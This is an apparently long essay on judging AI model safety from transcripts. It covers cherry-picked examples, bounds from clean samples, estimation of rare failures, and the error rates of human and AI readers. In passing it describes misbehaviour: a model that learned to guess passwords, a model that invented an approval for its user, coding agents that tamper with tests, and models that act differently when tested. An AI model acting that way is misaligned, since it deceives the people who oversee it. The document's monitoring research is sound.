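Each of the ten passages about legal language either fits or doesn't, so selection hides more than it would with graded scores. The best of 200 graded scores still tends to be higher when the true value is higher, but ten fitting passages picked from 200 look the same whether the true rate is 30% or 90%. For yes-or-no data, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, find that an evaluator with a high bar for acceptance loses when researchers select which subjects to study or which results to report. An evaluator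 with a low bar can gain from the selection of subjects, because bad news then becomes especially convincing. Similarly, if researchers free to show the best ten of 20 passages still had to include one that didn't fit, the claim of 90% would be almost ruled out, because fewer than ten of 20 would fit less than once in a million times if the claim were true.

These benefits depend on the evaluator knowing k. An evaluator who mistakes the best of ten normally distributed scores for a random one overestimates by 1.54 standard deviations on average. In the 2018 version, uncertainty about k generally reduces the evaluator's gain but doesn't always eliminate it. With normal noise, even an evaluator who doesn't suspect selection can benefit if she was initially strongly inclined to reject, because the inflated scores lead her to accept more good cases than bad ones that she would otherwise have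 rejected. A developer can hardly rely on this, though.

Real audiences seem to correct too little for selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tests the theory in the laboratory. People playing the researcher selected samples as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the prediction. The researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample, whereas in theory they sometimes lose. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) goes further and models a receiver who averages the items shown as if nobody had selected them. The experimental evidence it cites supports the weaker claim that people are sceptical, but not sceptical enough.

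*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a proposer who picks one option out of many and a responder who treats that selection as a reason to doubt the option. The ability to cherry-pick damages trust even when options that suit both sides are often available, and both sides may want the responder to be better informed. A developer with a good model therefore has its own reason to give up choosing the examples, if it can prove that it has done so.

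### Catching cherry-picking afterwards

One alternative is to let developers choose examples freely and have auditors catch those who abuse that freedom. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that this rarely works. The paper looks at statements about what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. In its fictional example, a bank's model refuses Alice a loan. The bank tells her that she would have got it with a higher income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she had been a man. The bank had said that it prefers explanations that change fewer things, so it should have given her the second explanation.

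An explanation is defined as cherry-picked if a given set of models and explanation methods could have produced another one that ranks higher under a given utility function. Applying this definition requires knowing the true models, methods and utility function, but an auditor knows only what the provider states about them.

Hinns and colleagues tested what auditors could find with different amounts of access. In their test on the Adult dataset, a collection of census records, the provider secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status. First they gave the auditor everything, including the code and the random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. When the provider claimed to pick the explanation closest to the original case, the auditor could rerun the procedure and see that the provider often hadn't. When the provider claimed to pick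 the explanation with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases and eight in the first 100. At that rate, a random check of ten cases would find nothing about 43% of the time. Many explanations tied for the fewest changes, so the provider could usually pick one that avoided those three attributes.

With less access, the auditor has to judge whether the explanations look worse than honest ones would. Hinns and colleagues varied the random seeds of the model and the explanation method, and ran each setting with and without the secret restriction, for 200 runs on the same 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run did better on the stated measure. The method stops at the first explanation that works, and barring some features sometimes led it to a simpler one. Changing the seed often affected quality more than the cherry-picking did, so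 an auditor who looked only at quality would have had little evidence of the cherry-picking.

A provider can also choose the standard after seeing the results, which Hinns and colleagues call omittance. In one of their examples, an explanation ranks third by number of changes but first by a common measure of distance. The provider reports the distance measure and looks consistent. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by producing a single better alternative, but can rule it out only by checking every alternative, including runs the provider never mentioned. Reproducing the published run exactly confirms that the stated procedure can give that result, but doesn't show how many other procedures the provider tried.

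These experiments concern small models and tables of census data, but auditors would probably find cherry-picking harder to detect in eyeballed examples. Counterfactual explanations can be ranked by measures such as the number of changes they make to the input. A developer that publishes its "clearest" transcripts gives an auditor no ranking to check, and it could have varied the prompts, the model version and the length of the runs as well as the seed.

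### Fixing the rule in advance

Hinns and colleagues conclude that providers should have less freedom from the start, for instance through seeds declared in advance and shared standards for each field. Kasy (2021), in *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands*, describes the same idea for empirical research, where researchers can't cherry-pick if their choices are restricted.

In Haghtalab and colleagues' model of anecdotes, the sender also has a reason to want a representative example. If she commits to a selection rule before seeing her anecdotes, the difference between her preferences and the receiver's no longer affects which rule is best for her. The receiver knows the rule and will subtract any bias in it, so a biased rule gains her nothing and reduces precision for both of them. With normal or Laplace noise and enough anecdotes, her best rule is to send the anecdote closest to her own estimate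 of the truth, which is the most representative one she has.

People have long used chance to settle this kind of mistrust. Di Tillio and colleagues quote a challenge by the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont, published in 1662, to doctors who believed in bloodletting. He proposed that they divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers by casting lots, treat half each and "see how many funerals each of us will have", for a stake of 300 florins. Nobody knows whether the contest took place. Casting lots would have prevented either side from choosing the healthier patients.

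A selection rule fixed beforehand is useful mainly because it lets readers calculate how strongly the examples support the claim. If the researchers publish a program that will draw ten passages at random, and then publish whatever it draws, the ratio of 59,049 applies. The rule even limits what they can gain by cheating. If they secretly try 100 seeds and publish the most flattering draw, and the critic is right, the chance that any of the draws contains only fitting passages is about 0.0006, so the ratio is still about 1,700. Choosing among whole draws therefore weakens the evidence far less than picking single passages from a pool of 200, which destroyed it completely. The protection is weaker when the sample is smaller or the rival claim predicts a closer share of fitting passages. With three passages instead of ten, a search through 100 seeds would find a draw with only fitting passages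 93% of the time, even if the critic is right.

An outsider can close this gap by choosing the seed after the developer has fixed the rule and the set of passages. Somebody still has to make sure the developer follows the rule. Random allocation is standard in medicine, yet Di Tillio and colleagues cite reports of investigators who held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Trials with poorly concealed allocation reported treatment effects about 40% larger than properly randomised trials did.

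A published rule for choosing examples can still be a bad one. "We will show the ten strongest activations" is transparent, but those ten passages are little evidence about weaker activations. A random draw from test transcripts supports claims about how the model behaves in tests, but not about how it behaves with real users if that differs. Publishing the rule also doesn't make ten examples enough to rule out something rare, or help a reader who can't recognise the problem in the examples.

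A fixed rule for choosing examples shouldn't stop staff from reporting what they find outside it. Staff reading by hand noticed the practice tasks that taught Mythos 5.1 to guess passwords, and a random draw of ten would probably have missed those tasks.

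## How many examples must be read, and what does finding nothing show?

Suppose a developer draws 300 transcripts at random and a reader finds no problem in any of them. Problems may still exist, but they can't be very common, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on their rate.

### The rule of three

Let p be the share of all transcripts that contain the problem. If the transcripts are independent and the reader misses nothing, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

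(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 transcripts contains the problem, the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size) gives an upper bound of about 1% on its rate. At any higher rate, more than 95% of samples that size would include at least one transcript with the problem. The rule goes back to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications so far, but only for samples of more than 30. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. For 0 events in 20 trials, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a bound of 13.9%, where the rule would give 15%.

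The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so the bound alone doesn't show that it is 95%. It is almost exactly 95% for someone who started out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that developers should publish such bounds instead of announcing that they observed no harmful outputs. A run with no harmful outputs on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, gives a bound of 0.57%. Kaur also calculates that the same run favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A run with one harmful output would still favour 0.5% over 1%, by nearly 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five.

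### Readers who miss problems

A reader with sensitivity s notices a problem with probability s when it is there, and so flags a share s × p of the transcripts. The rule of three then limits s × p, and the bound on p becomes

p ≤ 3 / (n × s)

If a reader finds no problems in 300 transcripts, the upper bound on the true rate is 2% if the reader catches half the problems and 5% if the reader catches a fifth. Catching only a fifth is realistic for some automated readers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a recall (sensitivity) of about 0.2 for a model that judged the conversations of a commercial AI agent. Someone who knows only that such a judge flagged nothing, and has no independent human check of it, can't bound the true rate at all.

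If the reader does flag something, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 estimates the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the probability that the reader passes a clean transcript. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to models that grade other models. Suppose a reader with a sensitivity of 0.5 flags six of 300 transcripts. If the reader never flags a clean transcript, the estimated share of bad transcripts is 4%. If the specificity is 0.99, about three of the six flags would be false alarms, and the estimate drops to about 2%.

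The sensitivity is itself an estimate. A reader who finds 10 of 20 planted problems might have a true detection rate of only 30%, which would raise the bound for 300 clean transcripts from 2% to 3.3%. The higher figure is cautious because it combines two pessimistic limits, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several 95% limits makes the result more pessimistic than 95% suggests.

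### Transcripts that resemble each other

Now suppose that the 300 transcripts come from only ten tasks, with 30 runs of each. If a task never triggers the problem, its thirtieth clean run adds very little to the first. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of a task turn out the same way. With m runs per task, the standard correction is

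effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For a correlation of 0.2, this gives 300 / 6.8, or about 44 independent transcripts, and a bound of about 7%.

Kaur calls this a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. In this example, that model gives a much lower bound, about 3.3%. But if some tasks never produce the problem and the others all produce it equally often, the bound is 6.5% at the same correlation. An assessor who doesn't know how the problem is spread across tasks should therefore use a bound near 7%. Clean transcripts don't show how it is spread, and ρ can't be estimated from them either, because they contain no problems to correlate. The value of ρ has to come from other failures or from an assumption.

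| How the reader got 300 clean transcripts | 95% upper bound on the problem rate |
|---|---|
| Independent transcripts, perfect reader | 1% |
| Independent transcripts, reader catches half | 2% |
| Independent transcripts, reader catches one in five | 5% |
| Ten tasks, correlation 0.2, perfect reader | about 7% |
| Ten tasks, correlation 0.2, reader catches half | about 14% |
| Ten tasks, correlation 1, perfect reader | 26% |

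Applying both corrections in full gives the 14%. That is too pessimistic if the reader misses problems at random, because a task that keeps producing the problem gives the reader several chances to catch it. If the reader fails to recognise one task's problem every time, the extra chances don't help and the 14% isn't too pessimistic. Reading one run from each of 300 tasks would take about as long and remove the need to correct for related transcripts.

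Published figures often leave out what a reader needs for this correction. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted harmful results by prompt, not by response. Readers therefore can't tell from the card what share of responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

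### Looking for a rare failure

Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 runs. The chance that 300 random transcripts include at least one failure is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

A reader would need about 30,000 clean transcripts to lower the 95% bound to that rate. Even for a single prompt, one clean answer is weak evidence that the model won't answer it harmfully another time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

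A filter can make the search much more efficient. Say the developer has a million runs, of which 100 are failures, and an automatic filter flags 1% of the runs and catches 90% of the failures. The 10,000 flagged runs then include 90 failures, a rate of 0.9% instead of 0.01%. The chance of finding at least one in 300 flagged transcripts is

1 − 0.991³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

Finding no failures in 300 random transcripts favors "the model never fails" over "it fails once in 10,000 runs" by a likelihood ratio of 1.03. If the 300 transcripts were flagged ones, the ratio is 15.

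The likelihood ratio of 15 assumes that the filter catches 90% of the failures. If it caught only 20%, the chance of finding one would be 45%, and if it missed this kind of failure entirely, the chance would be zero. An assessor who thinks it equally likely that the filter catches 90% of such failures and that it catches none should expect a clean result 53% of the time even from the model that fails. This doubt about the filter lowers the likelihood ratio from 15 to 1.9.

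The filter is hard to check. The developer can test it on known or planted failures, but this measures its recall only for failures of those kinds. The direct check is to read random transcripts that the filter did not flag. If it had missed all 100 failures, they would be spread among 990,000 unflagged runs. To rule that out, a reader would have to go through about 30,000 of those runs without finding a failure, which is as much reading as the filter was supposed to save. The developer still has reason to read some random transcripts as well as the flagged ones, because random reading doesn't require guessing in advance what the problem looks like.

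Researchers can also estimate the rate of a rare failure by making it more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to produce an unsafe version, sample from that, and correct the estimate by importance sampling. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, study a small model fine-tuned to write secure code. A sample of 2,000 runs typically contains no failure, but that doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities until failures become frequent, then use the results to calculate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly, and the method worked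 down to about 1 in 100,000 with roughly 1,000 labelled runs. Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers and an automatic judge for a failure that has already been defined.

### What prior belief adds

Software engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who has no useful prior knowledge, which they represent by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

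t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean transcripts, the chance that the next 300 are all clean is about 50%, and the chance that the next million are all clean is about 0.03%.

Butler and Finelli worked this out for aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

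Anyone who claims such reliability after a feasible test must have had most of that confidence beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. An observer who puts that chance at exactly 50% after the test could have put it at 45.8% before, so the test added about four percentage points.

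A good track record can justify some prior belief, though not much. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it before, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last five models all proved safe could start out 86% confident that the sixth is safe. This assumes that the new model resembles the earlier ones and that the developer knows those were safe.

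Assessors find it hard to state a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, they state only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". The method then searches all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

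The simplest case is an assessor who has confidence θ that the system has no faults at all and wants to claim that its failure rate is no higher than b. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining belief just above b, because those are the unacceptable systems most likely to pass the test. After n independent clean runs, confidence in the claim is at least

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. With that prior, 209 clean runs give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with about 300 under the rule of three. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the prior reduces the number of runs needed from about 30,000 to 21,000. After 300 clean runs, confidence in a rate that low rises only from 70% to 70.6%.

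The same paper shows that clean runs can reduce confidence if the assessor doubts that they are independent. A system with a small but real failure rate should fail eventually, so an extremely long clean record begins to look like the same test repeated. This can't happen if the system might be free of faults, since a perfect system would produce a clean record of any length. That exception is harder to claim for a language model, because it picks its words at random and nearly every output has a probability above zero. The assessor would have to argue that the failure rate is too small to matter.

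*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against assuming the worst. It holds that "it is better to be candid than conservative", partly because a deliberately pessimistic estimate can cause problems when someone uses it in a later decision. This objection is fair when both choices carry risks, as with two treatments for the same patient. It is weaker when a developer is arguing for its own product, because a sceptic who shares only the stated belief also has to accept the conservative figure.

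In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the rule for deciding that a test had passed could be trusted. AI developers are in a similar position, since they can produce a million transcripts far more easily than they can have them read well.

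### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A clean transcript doesn't reveal how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this and use it to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. For each test prompt they estimate the elicitation probability p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

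ψ = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, and extend the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the line puts the worst prompt in 100 at a score of −1.5 and the worst in 1,000 at −0.5, which correspond to a 1% and a 19% chance of producing the behaviour. It then predicts 0.5 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.5 for the worst in 100,000, or 55% and 80%. A developer could therefore test 1,000 prompts, find none that usually produces the behaviour, and still learn that a larger release will probably include one that does.

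The main experiments tested whether Claude models would give instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, against 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the forecast was right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

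Later results are mixed. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of using the fixed sentence. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and predicted it well. This was an easier test, because the second group was only about twice as large as the first and came from the same random split.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They trace the largest errors to rare kinds of input. In one constructed test, 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A sample of 44 prompts contained none of these about 87% of the time, so the line described only the ordinary prompts. A larger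 set of 891 usually included at least one. They propose fine-tuning the model until its scores follow the line, which reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in that test. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk.

### Conditions outside the sample

Every bound so far applies to the population from which the examples were drawn. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of actual use. Kaur shows that without such an assumption, a clean test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use. A model could fail on every input of one type and still produce any number of clean transcripts if the test omits that type. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could also produce clean transcripts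 and then fail in use.

Small differences between prompts can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million as originally worded and 19% for one rewording. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match real attacks.

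If a developer knows what share of use its test leaves out, it can at least calculate the worst case. Suppose that 300 clean transcripts bound the problem rate at 1% for the situations in the test, which make up 95% of real use. The model might fail every time in the other 5%, so the bound for all use is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. Reading 3,000 clean transcripts from the test instead of 300 would lower this only to 5.1%. Adding 30 clean transcripts from the missing 5% to the original 300 would lower it to about 1.4%.

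## How reliable are the people and models that do the looking?

People and AIs who read transcripts miss real problems and see patterns that aren't there. The misses make a batch with no reported problems less reassuring, and the false patterns make a striking example less convincing. Psychologists, radiologists and statisticians have measured both kinds of error, mostly with pictures.

### Missing what is there

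In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for targets in images that resembled baggage scans. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose about fourfold when the share of images with a target was cut from 50% to 1%. People who seldom find anything tend to give up sooner and to dismiss ambiguous cases.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. The false alarm rate was 20%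 in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

On these figures, a clean reading favours "no cancer" by a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7, in the clinic and 0.73 / 0.12, or about 6, in the laboratory. The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But a developer that tests its readers on a set where half the transcripts are bad could easily overestimate how strongly a clean result counts as evidence in ordinary use.

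Very rare targets can be much harder to spot. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Broad targets are also harder to spot. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for members of broad categories at the same time. When the two were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category members. When the category members were rarer, people missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category members. A reader told to report "anything alarming" is looking for a target that is both broad and rare.

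Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty responses, which people can correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. Haste would be less of a problem for transcript readers, who aren't pressing a key every few seconds and can go back, but their minds have plenty of time to wander during a long transcript.

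People also overlook things because they are looking for something else. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked radiologists to search for nodules. About 83% didn't notice the gorilla. Experience may make this worse. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because experts have learned to filter out what doesn't matter to the task.

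The same thing happens with text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and asked them to describe any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence. When it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% of the doctors noted it, but only 22% did when it described a normal eye examination in a passage about bones. Some may have noticed the sentence without writing it down. Still, colleagues who knew a sentence had been inserted found it readily.

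This is probably the closest of these experiments to reading transcripts. The approval that Fable 5.1 invented for its user looked like the text around it, so it was more like the eye examination than the line from *Doctor Who*.

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. They asked one group to test three specific hypotheses and say what else it could conclude, and asked the other group only what it could conclude. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. The odds of finding it were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses, though the comparison included only 33 students.

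Critics objected that the hypotheses were a deliberate distraction. Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021) that they wanted to test that distraction, and that the gorilla showed only whether students had plotted the data. So most of the students who missed it, unlike the radiologists, had not looked at the picture. The equivalent for transcripts is a reviewer who searches for "password" and counts the matches but never reads a run from beginning to end.

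The causes of these misses should carry over to transcripts, where serious misbehaviour is rare and readers often have a question in mind, but the miss rates don't. Someone searching a scan for a weapon has everything on one screen. A transcript reader may have to compare two statements a hundred pages apart, but can also search the text and check a claim against the log. The gorilla experiments also measure whether people notice something irrelevant to their task, so a radiologist who misses a gorilla may still find every nodule.

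### Seeing what is not there

With plots, statisticians worry instead that people will see patterns that mean nothing. Li, Cook and colleagues write in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) that "People will almost always see a pattern", so the useful question is whether chance alone would produce a similar one. They mention a published study in which researchers read too much into the separation between groups of genes in a plot, although the groups did not differ in gene expression.

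In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) borrow the police lineup as a remedy. In one example, they ask whether housing costs in US cities are related to climate.

1. The analyst states the null hypothesis, which is that housing costs have nothing to do with climate.
2. A program makes 19 null datasets by shuffling the housing costs among the cities. This keeps every cost and every climate score but breaks any link between them.
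3. The program draws all 20 plots in the same way and puts the real one in a random position.
4. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different from the others.
5. If the viewer picks the real plot, the result has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is like the 19 shuffled ones, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. The lineup suits eyeballed examples, which have no scoring rule, because nobody has to say in advance what the pattern will look like. How strongly a correct pick supports the discovery also depends on how often viewers find a real effect. If they would pick the real plot 80% of the time when the effect exists, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. With 20 plots and one viewer, the ratio cannot exceed 20.

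More viewers can provide stronger evidence. If three of five independent viewers pick the real plot, the binomial p-value is about 0.001. But viewers of the same lineup aren't fully independent, because a plot that stands out by chance stands out to all of them. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) reports a lineup in which 11 of 73 viewers chose the real plot. The binomial formula would give about 0.001 here too, but the published p-value is 0.017.

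The same method works for a feature researchers have labelled "legal language". They pick 19 random directions in the model's activations and collect the ten passages that score highest on each, as they did for the real feature. Someone who has seen neither the label nor the passages then gets all 20 sets in random order and picks the one with the clearest common theme. Random directions are a better null comparison than random passages because choosing the top ten can itself create an apparent theme, and even networks with random weights yield features that seem meaningful.

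A correct pick is evidence that the feature has more of a theme than a random direction does. It doesn't show that the theme is legal language, since the passages might share only a formal tone. To test the label, the researchers could give a new viewer the label and take the other 19 sets from features that respond to other kinds of formal writing.

Suppose staff reading transcripts think a new version of a model has become evasive. They prepare 20 packets of ten transcripts on comparable tasks, one from the new version and 19 from the old, and ask an outsider which packet is the odd one out. The null hypothesis is that the two versions behave alike. If the new version merely writes longer answers, the outsider may pick its packet for their length, so the staff should match the packets for length or at least ask the outsider to explain the choice.

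The hard part of a lineup test is often producing the null plots. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) points out that a credible null model can be difficult to find and that one dataset may have several plausible ones, each of which needs its own lineup. A researcher can take the test alone if a program hides the position of the real plot, but only once, because they would recognize the plot the second time.

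A good numerical test, where one exists, takes less effort than a lineup but isn't always better. Li and colleagues compared viewers with standard tests of regression models and found that the tests were too sensitive and would too often lead an analyst to reject an adequate model. A program can also take the viewer's place. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), a vision model scores how far each plot departs from what the null hypothesis predicts, and the real plot counts as a discovery only if it scores higher than all 19 null plots.

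Buja and colleagues also propose a "Rorschach" test, which measures how often a particular analyst sees structure in null plots. The analyst mustn't know whether the real plot is among them, because people who know there is nothing to find become complacent. A developer could apply this test by mixing transcripts of honest failures into a reader's ordinary work and counting how many the reader reports as sabotage. If the reader reports ten out of 100, a single report of sabotage from that reader is far from conclusive.

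### Measuring a reader

The simplest precaution is blinding, which means withholding information that could sway the reader's judgement. Someone who knows that a transcript comes from the "deceptive" model will probably find deception in it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK AI Security Institute, recommends not telling human raters what an AI reader decided or what result the researcher expects.

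A second reader shows how far a judgement depends on who makes it. The percentage of transcripts on which two readers agree can be misleading, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two readers would agree if each flagged the same share of transcripts but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In each row below, two readers judge 100 transcripts and agree on 90.

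| Both flag | Only one flags | Neither flags | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 (5 each) | 45 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 10 (5 each) | 85 | 82% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 10 (5 each) | 90 | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the readers agree on 90% of the transcripts but on none of the problems. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right, because two people with the same training may overlook the same line and agree that the transcript is clean.

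Measuring sensitivity requires knowing the right answers. The mammography study used seeding, which means planting known problems in the reader's normal work. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards.

Planted problems have to be rare, or the readers become more alert than usual. They also have to look natural, or the test will overstate how well readers do. Doctors noticed the *Doctor Who* line 75% of the time, and they would have seemed excellent readers if the test had not also included the eye examination. Even 50 planted problems give only a rough estimate. The radiologists found 35 of the 50 cancers planted in the clinic, so their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

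Seeding can also change the performance it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters and added trials with known targets, followed by feedback. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to about 76%. In another, students looked for both T's and O's, and those whose added trials all contained one letter got no better at finding the other. A reader's success at catching planted password theft is therefore weak evidence of how well the same reader would notice flattery.

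Seeding has a mixed record as a way to reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. A second reader is a natural alternative when misses come from lapses of attention. In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight.

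### AI readers of long transcripts

An AI reader doesn't get bored, and it can read every transcript a developer has. But someone still has to measure its errors, and the results so far vary greatly depending on what it is looking for.

*hacktrace* (2026) reports one of the more careful comparisons between an AI judge and a person. It studies coding agents that take shortcuts, such as writing in the expected answers or tampering with the tests. An outside annotator labelled 305 runs without knowing the AI judge's verdicts. In 97.0% of the runs, the annotator agreed with the study's labels on whether there was a shortcut (kappa 0.94). Agreement on the exact kind of shortcut was lower, at 78.5%. The annotator used a language model to help read the code, so the human check wasn't entirely independent of AI.

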